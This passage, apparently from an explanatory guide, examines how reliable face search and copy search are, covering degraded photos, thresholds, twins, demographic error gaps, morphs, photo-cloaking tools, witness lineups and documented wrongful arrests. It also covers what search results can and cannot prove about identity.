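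The researchers took the most recent police photo of each of 2,123 men and used ten AdaFace networks to search for him among older photos. They ran one set of searches with his own older photos in the index and another without them. When the query photo was sharp, the networks nearly always agreed if the man was in the index and usually disagreed if he wasn't. The researchers then repeated the searches with three damaged copies of each query photo. One was blurred, and the other two were shrunk to 18 by 18 and 14 by 14 pixels and enlarged again, which removed most of the detail. In the smallest version, the eyes were about 5 pixels apart, as they might be for a guest at the far end of the hall in a wedding photo.

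The table gives the results for an index with one older photo of each of 12,926 men. The first number in each cell is the share of searches for men in the index that the method accepted as matches. The second is the share of searches for men not in the index that it correctly rejected.

| Query photo | Fixed threshold | Best threshold for each quality level | All ten networks agree |
|---|---|---|---|
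| Sharp | 98.9% / 99.8% | 99.6% / 99.5% | 99.9% / 94.3% |
| Blurred | 22.6% / 100% | 87.5% / 87.8% | 79.2% / 97.6% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 22.8% / 100% | 86.6% / 86.3% | 78.1% / 96.4% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.6% / 100% | 63.2% / 62.3% | 27.7% / 98.1% |

The fixed threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.495, worked almost perfectly for sharp photos. With the worst photos, it accepted only 0.6% to 1.7% of the men who were present across all the indexes in the study, because the scores of true matches had fallen far below 0.495. The best threshold for these photos was 0.31.

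An engine can't simply switch to a threshold of 0.31, because it would then accept many more strangers whenever someone uploaded a sharp photo. Even for the worst photos, more than a third of the absent men were wrongly accepted at 0.31. The results in the middle column are also unrealistically good, because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing which men were present. A real engine would have to estimate the quality of each photo and guess the right threshold.

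Requiring the networks to agree avoids this problem, because agreement depends on whom each network ranks first, not on how high the score is. It was about as accurate overall as the best threshold on damaged photos, but it missed more of the men who were present and accepted far fewer strangers.

Requiring all ten networks to agree was also a much more reliable way to identify the right man. A search can correctly conclude that someone is in the index and still return the wrong person. When the man was in the index and all ten networks agreed on a match, the match was correct in 97% to 100% of cases, even with the worst photos. With the best threshold, the figure for those photos was 66% to 84%, depending on the index.

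Suppose 100 men are in the index and the only photos available to search for them are of the worst kind. The ten networks would agree on about 28 of the men and get about 27 right. The threshold would accept about 63, with roughly 42 to 53 right and 10 to 21 wrong. An investigator who can check every lead might prefer the threshold, but the ten networks would be safer for someone who is likely to believe the first result.

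With two networks instead of ten, the method accepted more of the men who were in the index when their photos were worst (52%, up from 28%), but it rejected fewer of the men who weren't (75%, down from 98%). Having more photos of each man also helped. With four older photos in the index instead of one, all ten networks agreed on 89% of the men in the 18-pixel photos, up from 78%. Ana would probably be easier to find in a poor photo if she had several good ones online.

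These results may not carry over to the web. Pangelinan and colleagues damaged good photos artificially, while a real snapshot may be blurred, dark and taken from the side all at once. They tested only Black men, and their ten networks shared the same design and training photos. Their largest index had about 52,000 images. An index of billions would contain far more lookalikes, and all ten networks might pick the same one. The researchers don't know whether image quality would still matter more than index size at that scale.

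The method would also require ten embeddings for each face, so the compressed embeddings for 10 billion faces would take up 6.4 terabytes instead of 640 gigabytes. That much storage is still affordable, but each search would take about ten times as much computation.

#### When poor photos match strangers

The fixed threshold failed safely in this experiment, by returning nothing. Other software can fail by matching the wrong person. Grother shows two different people getting a high score in a comparison involving a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels, and recommends keeping such images out of the network. The embedding of such an image may be close to those of many people, as happened with the blank pictures in WebFace42M.

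Grother names low resolution and demographic differences as the two technical sources of false positives in live surveillance, and gives the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid as an example. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission said that the chain's face recognition system had produced thousands of false positives.

Distance has a similar effect to low resolution. In the video tests, Hom and colleagues found that software could still recognise cooperative people at 300 metres through a long lens, even when warm air distorted the picture. From 650 metres, accuracy fell sharply.

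### Turned heads

Face recognition works best when the person looks almost straight at the camera. In one of Grother's examples of ideal conditions, the head turns no more than 5 degrees left, right, up or down, and tilts no more than 8 degrees.

Modern networks recognize turned heads much better than those limits suggest. Klare reports that several algorithms could match a profile mugshot to the right front-on mugshot among 1.6 million in about 95% of searches. The 5% miss rate is still about 50 times the rate for front-on mugshots, in a smaller index. In the three years to April 2025, error rates for heads turned more than 45 degrees fell by more than two-thirds, while one-to-one accuracy on ordinary mugshots hardly changed.

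A turned head can also increase false matches. Grother reports results in which the rates of false matches and missed matches in one-to-one comparisons both rise as the head turns further. A strong match between a side-view photo and a stranger isn't necessarily a fluke.

### Ageing and childhood photos

Ageing lowers accuracy for adults less than it used to. Grother compares two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. In 2014, software from the company Cogent gave them a score that 48% of pairs of strangers would also reach, so the score was effectively no evidence that they showed the same man. Software from 2024 and 2025 gave them a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

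Grother also searched for himself. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to an index of 12 million other people, then used ten recent algorithms to search it with earlier and later photos. The portrait came first with a high score for several photos, including one from 2021, one in shadow and one taken fully from the side in 2014. Results were worse for three other photos. For one, the portrait came first but with a weak score. For another, only one algorithm found it, in 15th place. For the third, it didn't appear in the first 50 results.

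This test covered one man and a few photos he picked himself, so it can't give an error rate. But its 17-year gap is more than twice the eight years between Ana's two photos. If the wedding photo is reasonably sharp and she is facing the camera, ageing alone shouldn't stop a good engine from finding it, though the dim hall is a bigger risk.

Childhood photos are harder to match because a face changes much more between the ages of 6 and 16 than between 30 and 40. Grother lists children among the remaining sources of error, and NIST has found that false matches are also more common among the very young. Apple says that the chance of a false match with Face ID, the face recognition on its phones, is higher among children under 13 because their distinct facial features may not have fully developed. A search with Ana's portrait may therefore miss her school photos, and a search with a school photo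 may return other children.

### Twins and relatives

According to Grother, about 0.7% of people in the United States have an identical twin, compared with 0.5% in West Africa and 0.3% in East Asia. Another 2.4% of Americans are fraternal twins, who are no more closely related than other siblings.

When NIST searches its 12 million mugshots, some people who supposedly aren't in the index still get very high scores. Grother says some of them are twins or siblings of people in the index, and others are in the index under another identity, so the "false" match is correct. Raising the threshold enough to remove these matches would also remove a great many true ones.

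Klare suggests that algorithms may never be able to tell identical twins apart, and that systems should instead rely on other information, such as a name or date of birth. A web face search has no reliable information of this kind. If Ana had an identical twin with a public profile, the engine could rank the twin's photos above her own, with convincing scores for both.

Siblings who aren't twins are less of a problem than twins but more common. Apple's warning about Face ID also covers siblings who look alike. Photos of siblings often appear on the same pages, so a search for Ana could find her sister in the same wedding gallery, and a user might take the shared surname and guest list as confirmation that the sister is Ana.

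### Differences between demographic groups

False matches are much more common for some groups than for others. NIST has found higher false match rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young, although the size of the differences varies greatly between algorithms.

Grother gives figures for software that Innovatrics submitted in 2023. The software used the same threshold for everyone, and each comparison was between two people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

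| Group | False match rate | Expected false matches among 10,000 people of the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men aged 21–35 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 | 139 |

The last column comes from simple multiplication. A search engine would need a far stricter threshold than this one, so its numbers would be much lower, but a large gap between the groups could well remain.

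NIST measures the same effect in searches. Its index for this test has 727,975 border photos of 349,746 adults from four regions, and the query photos are high-quality, similar to visa photos. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who weren't in the index returned a false match about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. NIST also highlights a rate for West African women about 19 times the European one.

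Part of the difference comes from the makeup of the index. It contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman has 3.4 times as many chances of a false match within her own group. If nearly all false matches come from the same group, adjusting for this would reduce the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold per comparison. The same adjustment would widen the gap for West African women from 19-fold to about 50-fold per comparison, because the index has only 10,675 of them.

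These differences aren't inevitable. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, and the make-up of the index alone might explain that gap. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. This suggests that the photos a company trains and tests on matter a great deal.

An engine could reduce the gap by using a stricter threshold for some groups, but NIST notes that a system usually can't adjust to the person in the photo. Raising the threshold for everyone would protect the groups with the most false matches but cause more misses in the others. The threshold matters less if the engine simply shows a long list of results. A search for an elderly Nigerian woman will then return more convincing false matches than a search for a young Polish man, and the user won't be able to see this from the results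 page.

How this affects PimEyes results is unknown because the make-up of its index is not public. A group with few photos online might get fewer false matches despite a higher error rate per comparison.

### Swapped, blended and generated faces

A manipulated picture can be a problem even for accurate software because it may no longer have one correct match. If someone pastes another woman's face over Ana's, the picture should normally match only the other woman, but a crude swap that leaves part of Ana's face visible could match both.

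A morph, which blends two people's faces into a single image that resembles both, is harder. Grother illustrates it with a blend of George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Morphs worry border agencies because two people could share a passport if both match its photo. In a web index, a morph could appear in searches for either person, and each result would be partly correct.

Software can detect some morphs. A detector that examines only the suspicious picture works well if it was trained on morphs from the same tool, but it tends to fail on morphs from other tools. Comparing the picture with a genuine photo of one of the people works more generally, because the software can look for traces of a second identity. A face search engine could try this with other photos from its index, but it would first have to determine which were genuine.

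If AI generated a face from scratch, any match to a real person is false. The engine will still return the most similar real faces, as it does for anyone who isn't in the index. If a scammer uses a generated portrait on a dating profile, a face search may lead the victim to an innocent stranger. A reverse image search is more useful in that case because it can find other profiles that use the same picture.

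### Altering photos to avoid a match

Some people try to keep a face search from matching their photos. Grother calls this evasion, which means trying to get a low similarity score against one's own earlier photos. Wearing sunglasses or a mask can help, but it also spoils the picture.

Protective software also tries to prevent a match, using changes to the photo that people hardly notice. A face network computes its embedding from thousands of pixel values, and small changes to many of them at once can move the embedding a long way. The software calculates which changes have the largest effect and applies them before the owner posts the photo. If Ana treats a new holiday photo this way, its similarity to her studio portrait might fall from 0.80 to 0.25, well below a threshold of 0.70, but her friends would still recognise her at once.

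The treated photos must also fail to match one another. If the software moved all of Ana's photos towards the same false embedding, a search with one of them would find the rest. Protego, a 2025 method, is designed to prevent this. It builds a mask from the shape of the user's face and fits it to the pose in each photo. In its developers' tests, it made treated photos much harder to find with several face networks, including ones it was not designed against.

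Such tests can't guarantee protection from a real engine. PimEyes hasn't said which network it uses, and a company can replace its network at any time and compute new embeddings from the same photos. The treated photo stays online for years, but changes that work against today's network may have little effect on the next one.

Protective software also cannot change photos that are already in an index. Ana's untreated portrait is still on her employer's website, and the wedding photo is still in her friend's gallery. Anyone who searches with the portrait can find the wedding photo, with the same score of 0.74 as before. Her friends would also have to treat every photo they post of her, because one clear, untreated picture on a page with her name is enough to identify her.

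The changes also do little to stop a search for copies. They barely alter the broad pattern of light and dark, so the treated holiday photo should have nearly the same perceptual hash as the original. If someone copies it to another website, TinEye could still find it there.

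## What a search result is evidence of

Both kinds of search return pictures on web pages, but the user usually wants to know something more, such as a stranger's name or whether a dating profile is genuine. Reaching that conclusion from a result takes several steps, and a high similarity score helps with only one of them.

### What a copy match supports

Suppose TinEye finds the blogger's cropped copy in a search for Ana's portrait. This is good evidence that the portrait, or a picture made from it, was on the blogger's page when the crawler visited. The user can check the match by eye, since a true copy has the same stray hairs and creases in the blouse.

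People often draw other conclusions from such a match, but each of them needs evidence from somewhere else.

| Conclusion | What it also requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The woman has the name given on the page | A correct caption | The blogger confused Ana with a colleague |
| The blogger posted the picture first | A record of every earlier copy | The engine never indexed the employer's page |
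| The picture is authentic | An unedited original | Both copies come from the same retouched file |

A copy search can sometimes reveal that a picture isn't authentic. If a search with the face swap returns Ana's portrait, someone must have edited at least one of the two, but the match alone doesn't establish which. An earlier date for the portrait would help a little, but an engine usually records when its crawler found a picture, not when someone first published it. The photographer's other shots from the same session would be much better evidence.

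### From a face match to a name

A face match is evidence that one network produces similar embeddings for two faces. To name the person in the query photo, a user must also accept that the matched photo shows the same person and that the page it appears on labels it correctly. To name someone who used the query photo, such as the owner of a dating profile, the user must also accept that the photo shows that person.

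| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Both photos show the same person | The engine found a lookalike, a sister or a twin |
| The page labels its photo correctly | A news site used the wrong archive picture |
| The query photo shows the person in question | A scammer used someone else's portrait |

The probabilities multiply, so each added uncertainty makes the conclusion less likely to be right. Suppose a user is 77% sure that a match shows the right woman, as in the earlier example where only one person in ten was in the index. If the page's label has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that both the match and the label are right is 0.77 × 0.95, or 73%. If there is also only an even chance that the profile belongs to the woman in its picture, the chance that all three hold is 37%. A much better engine that raised the first figure to 99% would raise the final one only to 47%.

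### A dating profile with Ana's portrait

Suppose David has been messaging "Elena", whose dating profile shows Ana's studio portrait. He saves the picture and runs both kinds of search.

The copy search can lead to Ana's employer only if the engine has indexed the portrait on the company's website. If it has, David learns that the company identifies the woman in the portrait as Ana. Either someone else is using her picture, or Ana is dating under another name to protect her privacy. If the search finds nothing, he learns little, because a scammer may have taken the portrait from a social network that TinEye doesn't crawl.

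The face search may find the wedding gallery or Ana's real accounts. It may also find the lookalike's account, and David could then accuse a woman who has nothing to do with the profile.

The two sets of results are more useful together.

| Copy search | Face search | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's page naming Ana | Different photos on other pages naming Ana | The portrait very probably shows Ana |
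| Employer's page naming Ana | Photos with several other names | The portrait probably shows Ana, and some of the face matches are probably strangers |
| Nothing | Different photos, all with one name | The name is a lead, but it depends on the face matches |
| The same portrait with another face | Other photos of the woman on the profile | Someone has edited one version of the portrait |
| Nothing | Nothing | Almost none |

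David can also use a copy search to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the face search returns ten pages and eight of them have the studio portrait, he has only three different photographs. The eight copies all get high scores because they are the same picture. Their captions may also have a single source, since websites often copy a caption along with its photo.

Different photographs aren't fully independent either. If the engine confuses Ana with the lookalike in one photo, it is likely to do so in others. David needs facts that don't come from the appearance of the face, such as a distinctive tattoo on the forearm, which lies outside the crop that the face network receives. A similar nose wouldn't help, because the engine was already searching for similar faces.

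Even if David were certain that the portrait shows Ana, he wouldn't know who is writing the messages. He could call the company at the number on its own website, ask to speak to Ana, and ask her privately whether the profile is hers. A video call with "Elena" would be weaker evidence, because software can now swap faces live.

### When a person checks the result

Police forces that use face recognition often describe a match as a lead for a person to check. The most obvious check is to compare the two faces by eye, but any lookalike in the results is there because the software already rated the faces as similar. The checker may also reject a correct match, for example because the person's hair is different in the two photos.

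Even professionals find the comparison difficult. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several tests of face examiners. In one from 2015, examiners compared a photo with the eight passport pictures that software ranked most similar, from an index of more than a million, and got about 70% right. That software was much weaker than today's, but better software may not make the job easier. Another study found that newer software returned strangers who looked more like the person being searched for, so people made more mistakes whether or not the right person was on the list.

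Longer candidate lists also made examiners less accurate. In the search that led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams in 2020, the software returned 243 candidates, and the examiner chose the ninth.

Even a witness who saw the culprit may not provide an independent check on a face search, because the witness may repeat the software's mistake in a photo lineup. In a lineup, the police show the witness a picture of the suspect among "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent. In a lawsuit for a Florida man, Robert Dillon, the American Civil Liberties Union argues that the police choose fillers who resemble the suspect, while the software selected the suspect for resembling the culprit (*First Amended Complaint*, 2026). An innocent suspect will therefore usually look more like the culprit than any filler does.

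### The Notre Dame lineup experiment

In July 2026, Argueta and colleagues published an experiment testing whether the size of the index affects the witness. They recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame and used police photos of Black men. Eight of the men served as the culprits, and each student had to identify six of them.

For each culprit, the researchers used an ArcFace network to search three galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photos. They excluded the culprit's own pictures and took the top result from each gallery, so every search produced an innocent lookalike. The average cosine similarity between the culprit and the lookalike rose from 0.18 in the smallest gallery to 0.25 in the middle one and 0.41 in the largest.

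Each six-picture lineup showed five fillers and either the culprit or one of his lookalikes. The fillers were the same in every lineup for a given culprit, so the researchers could change the lookalike without changing the rest of the lineup. These fillers ranked 21st to 25th in similarity to the culprit in the gallery of 5,000.

The students first learned the culprit's face by comparing one photo of him with eight others, which they sorted into two piles, four of him and four of other men. They couldn't continue until they had sorted them correctly. After a one-minute break, they looked at the six lineup pictures one at a time and answered yes or no to each. They could change their choice later but couldn't go back to an earlier picture. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

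| Lineup | Trials | Chose the culprit or lookalike | Chose a filler | Chose nobody | Average confidence when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present | 102 | 54.90% | 14.71% | 30.39% | 7.5 |
| Lookalike from 500 photos | 208 | 8.17% | 32.21% | 59.62% | 5.8 |
| Lookalike from 5,000 photos | 208 | 8.65% | 34.13% | 57.21% | 5.4 |
| Lookalike from 24,000 photos | 104 | 20.19% | 42.31% | 37.50% | 6.2 |

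Students chose the lookalike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the lookalikes from the smaller galleries. They chose fillers even more often, but each lineup had five fillers. With the largest gallery, the lookalike received 21 choices and the average filler about 9. With the smallest, the lookalike received 17 and the average filler 13. Only a choice of the lookalike is likely to lead to a wrongful arrest, because the police know that the fillers are innocent.

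The evidence on confidence is weaker. Argueta and colleagues conclude that larger galleries made students more confident in their mistakes, but the difference was statistically significant only between the galleries of 24,000 and 5,000. The averages also combine choices of fillers with choices of lookalikes, so they don't measure confidence in the lookalikes alone.

The main result depends on very few faces. Only six culprits appeared in the lineups for the largest gallery, so each of their lookalikes appeared about 17 times. One or two unusually convincing lookalikes could account for much of the increase. The largest gallery also came from a later release of the photo collection than the other two, so its size wasn't the only difference. Increasing the gallery from 500 to 5,000 photos made almost no difference to how often students chose the lookalike.

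All the men in the photos were Black, and the researchers didn't record the students' race, although people often find faces of other races harder to tell apart. The students had also studied several clear photos for up to five minutes, which witnesses to a crime can rarely do. They relied heavily on hairstyles, and some hesitated over real photos of the culprit, or rejected them, because his hair was different.

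Still, the result fits the finding that larger indexes are more likely to contain a close lookalike. Detroit's search in the Williams case covered about 49 million photos, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest gallery in the experiment. The effect on witnesses could well be larger at that scale, but nobody has measured it.

### Two wrongful arrests

In *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, Sottile reports for CNN that police in West Fargo, North Dakota, used Clearview AI while investigating a bank fraud. They searched with the photo on a fake ID that a suspect had used, and the system suggested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. They passed her name to the police in neighbouring Fargo, who had similar cases.

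The Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance photos. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) quotes the chief, Dave Zibolski, explaining that this mattered because the photo on a fake ID doesn't necessarily show the person using it. Public accounts don't establish whether the ID photo showed Lipps or a woman who resembled her. Either way, the match couldn't show that Lipps had been at the bank.

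Other evidence could have cleared her. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that, according to her lawsuit, her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the surveillance footage. Bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Fargo police told CNN they had also taken steps "independent of AI" to identify the suspect, but CNN couldn't determine what other evidence they had.

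Lipps spent more than five months in jail before her release on Christmas Eve 2025. The face match may not explain all of that time, because according to her lawsuit, Tennessee held her for several months while it resolved alleged probation violations from an earlier case. She says she lost her home and her car, and she sued for $10 million in September 2026.

Robert Dillon's case involved a police database. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a young girl to leave with him. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran surveillance images through FACES, which held more than 38.5 million mugshots, driver's licence photos and other images in 2022. FACES returned Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, with a score of 93%.

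Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* says that FACES uses algorithms from Idemia, which has since come first in NIST's mugshot tests, although FACES may have been using an older version of them. The images were far worse than mugshots. Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas sheriff among defendants in lawsuit over wrongful AI identification* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the police had taken low-quality pictures from a computer screen.

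A restaurant manager then picked Dillon's photo from a lineup. She had recognised the suspect as a regular customer but hadn't seen the incident with the girl. Her statement should have counted against the match, since someone who lives five hours away is unlikely to be a regular. A search of licence plate records also found no sign of Dillon's car near the restaurant. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, the police left these facts out of their arrest warrant application. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

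Much of this account comes from Dillon's lawyers, and the court has not ruled on it yet. The complaint lists 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face matches, and says that more than half involved a lineup in which a witness chose the wrong person. Cases become public only when someone discovers the mistake, so the true number could be much higher.

### Indiana's rule on lineups

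Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026), Indiana police who identify a suspect with face recognition may not hold a lineup unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025), though Argueta and colleagues date it to 2026.

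The police must find independent evidence before a witness sees the suspect's face, so they can't use a lineup as the first confirmation of a match. In a case like Dillon's, they would have needed a reason other than the 93% score to suspect him.

The same law changes how police run lineups in general. Officers must tell witnesses that the culprit may not be in the lineup and record how confident a witness is at the time (Sanford, 2025, *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*). But the law still allows an officer who knows which person is the suspect to run the lineup, and that officer could influence the witness unintentionally.

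Under the Indiana Code (2026), if the police break the rules, the defence can use this in court to support a claim that the witness made a mistake. That gives the rules more force than many departmental policies. Jacksonville Beach police already had a written policy that treated face matches only as leads, but it didn't say what evidence officers needed before applying for a warrant.

Indiana's rule doesn't say how strong the other evidence must be, so a vague resemblance to a witness's description might be enough. It also covers only lineups, so it might not have helped Lipps, whose case doesn't appear to have involved one. A similar bill in Florida failed in committee in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1202* (2026).

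Courts may impose a broader limit. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a fraudulent cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge said the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court hasn't decided whether he is liable.

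None of these rules applies to an ordinary PimEyes user. David doesn't need a warrant to send the lookalike an angry message or post her name online.

### Harm from correct matches

A face search can also cause harm when every result is correct. Suppose the dating profile really is Ana's, and she calls herself Elena because a former partner has been following her. If he recognises her, a search with her picture could lead him to the company where she works, and a more accurate engine would make this easier.

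A copy search could expose her too, because the studio portrait is also on her employer's website. She could prevent this by using a photo that appears nowhere else, but a face search could still connect the new photo to the portrait.

Köver quotes the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, which warns that PimEyes makes it easier to stalk and intimidate people without their knowledge. For example, a stranger could photograph Ana on a train and search PimEyes with the picture.

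A face search result that links someone to pornography can harm them whether the match is right or wrong. A wrong match may convince an employer that a woman appeared in a video she had nothing to do with. A correct match may reveal that she did appear in one years ago, or that a former partner published private pictures of her. Better face recognition would reduce the first kind of harm but not the second.

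The same search can help a stalker find Ana or help Ana find stolen pictures of herself. PimEyes' director, Giorgi Gobronidze, has argued that the user is the stalker, not the search engine. PimEyes' terms forbid searches for other people, but Bellingcat found no measures to prevent them, so the company relies on potential stalkers to follow the rule. PimEyes can restrict searches, as it did with children's faces. The EU's ban on untargeted scraping applies to the creation of the database rather than to each misuse of it.

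### Investigations and self-protection

Face search has also helped investigators find people whom other methods had missed. Bellingcat used PimEyes in an investigation by German journalists into Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the left-wing militant group Red Army Faction who had been in hiding for many years. PimEyes also helped identify people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

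Bellingcat advises never relying on PimEyes alone to establish that several pictures show the same person. An investigator should treat the result as a lead and check it by other means, which for a photo from the Capitol might include travel records, messages or a distinctive jacket in other footage from the same day. PimEyes now has a separate, invitation-only service for verified organisations such as police forces and banks, but verifying the customer doesn't make a match more reliable.

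People who want to protect themselves may need both kinds of search. A copy search is the natural choice for finding Ana's portrait reposted under another name. But if someone puts her face on another woman's body in a pornographic picture, she is much more likely to find it with a face search.

Ana could then run a copy search with the fake. If it finds the same picture with the other woman's face, she can show the website two versions of one photograph, identical except for the face, which is evidence that doesn't depend on resemblance.
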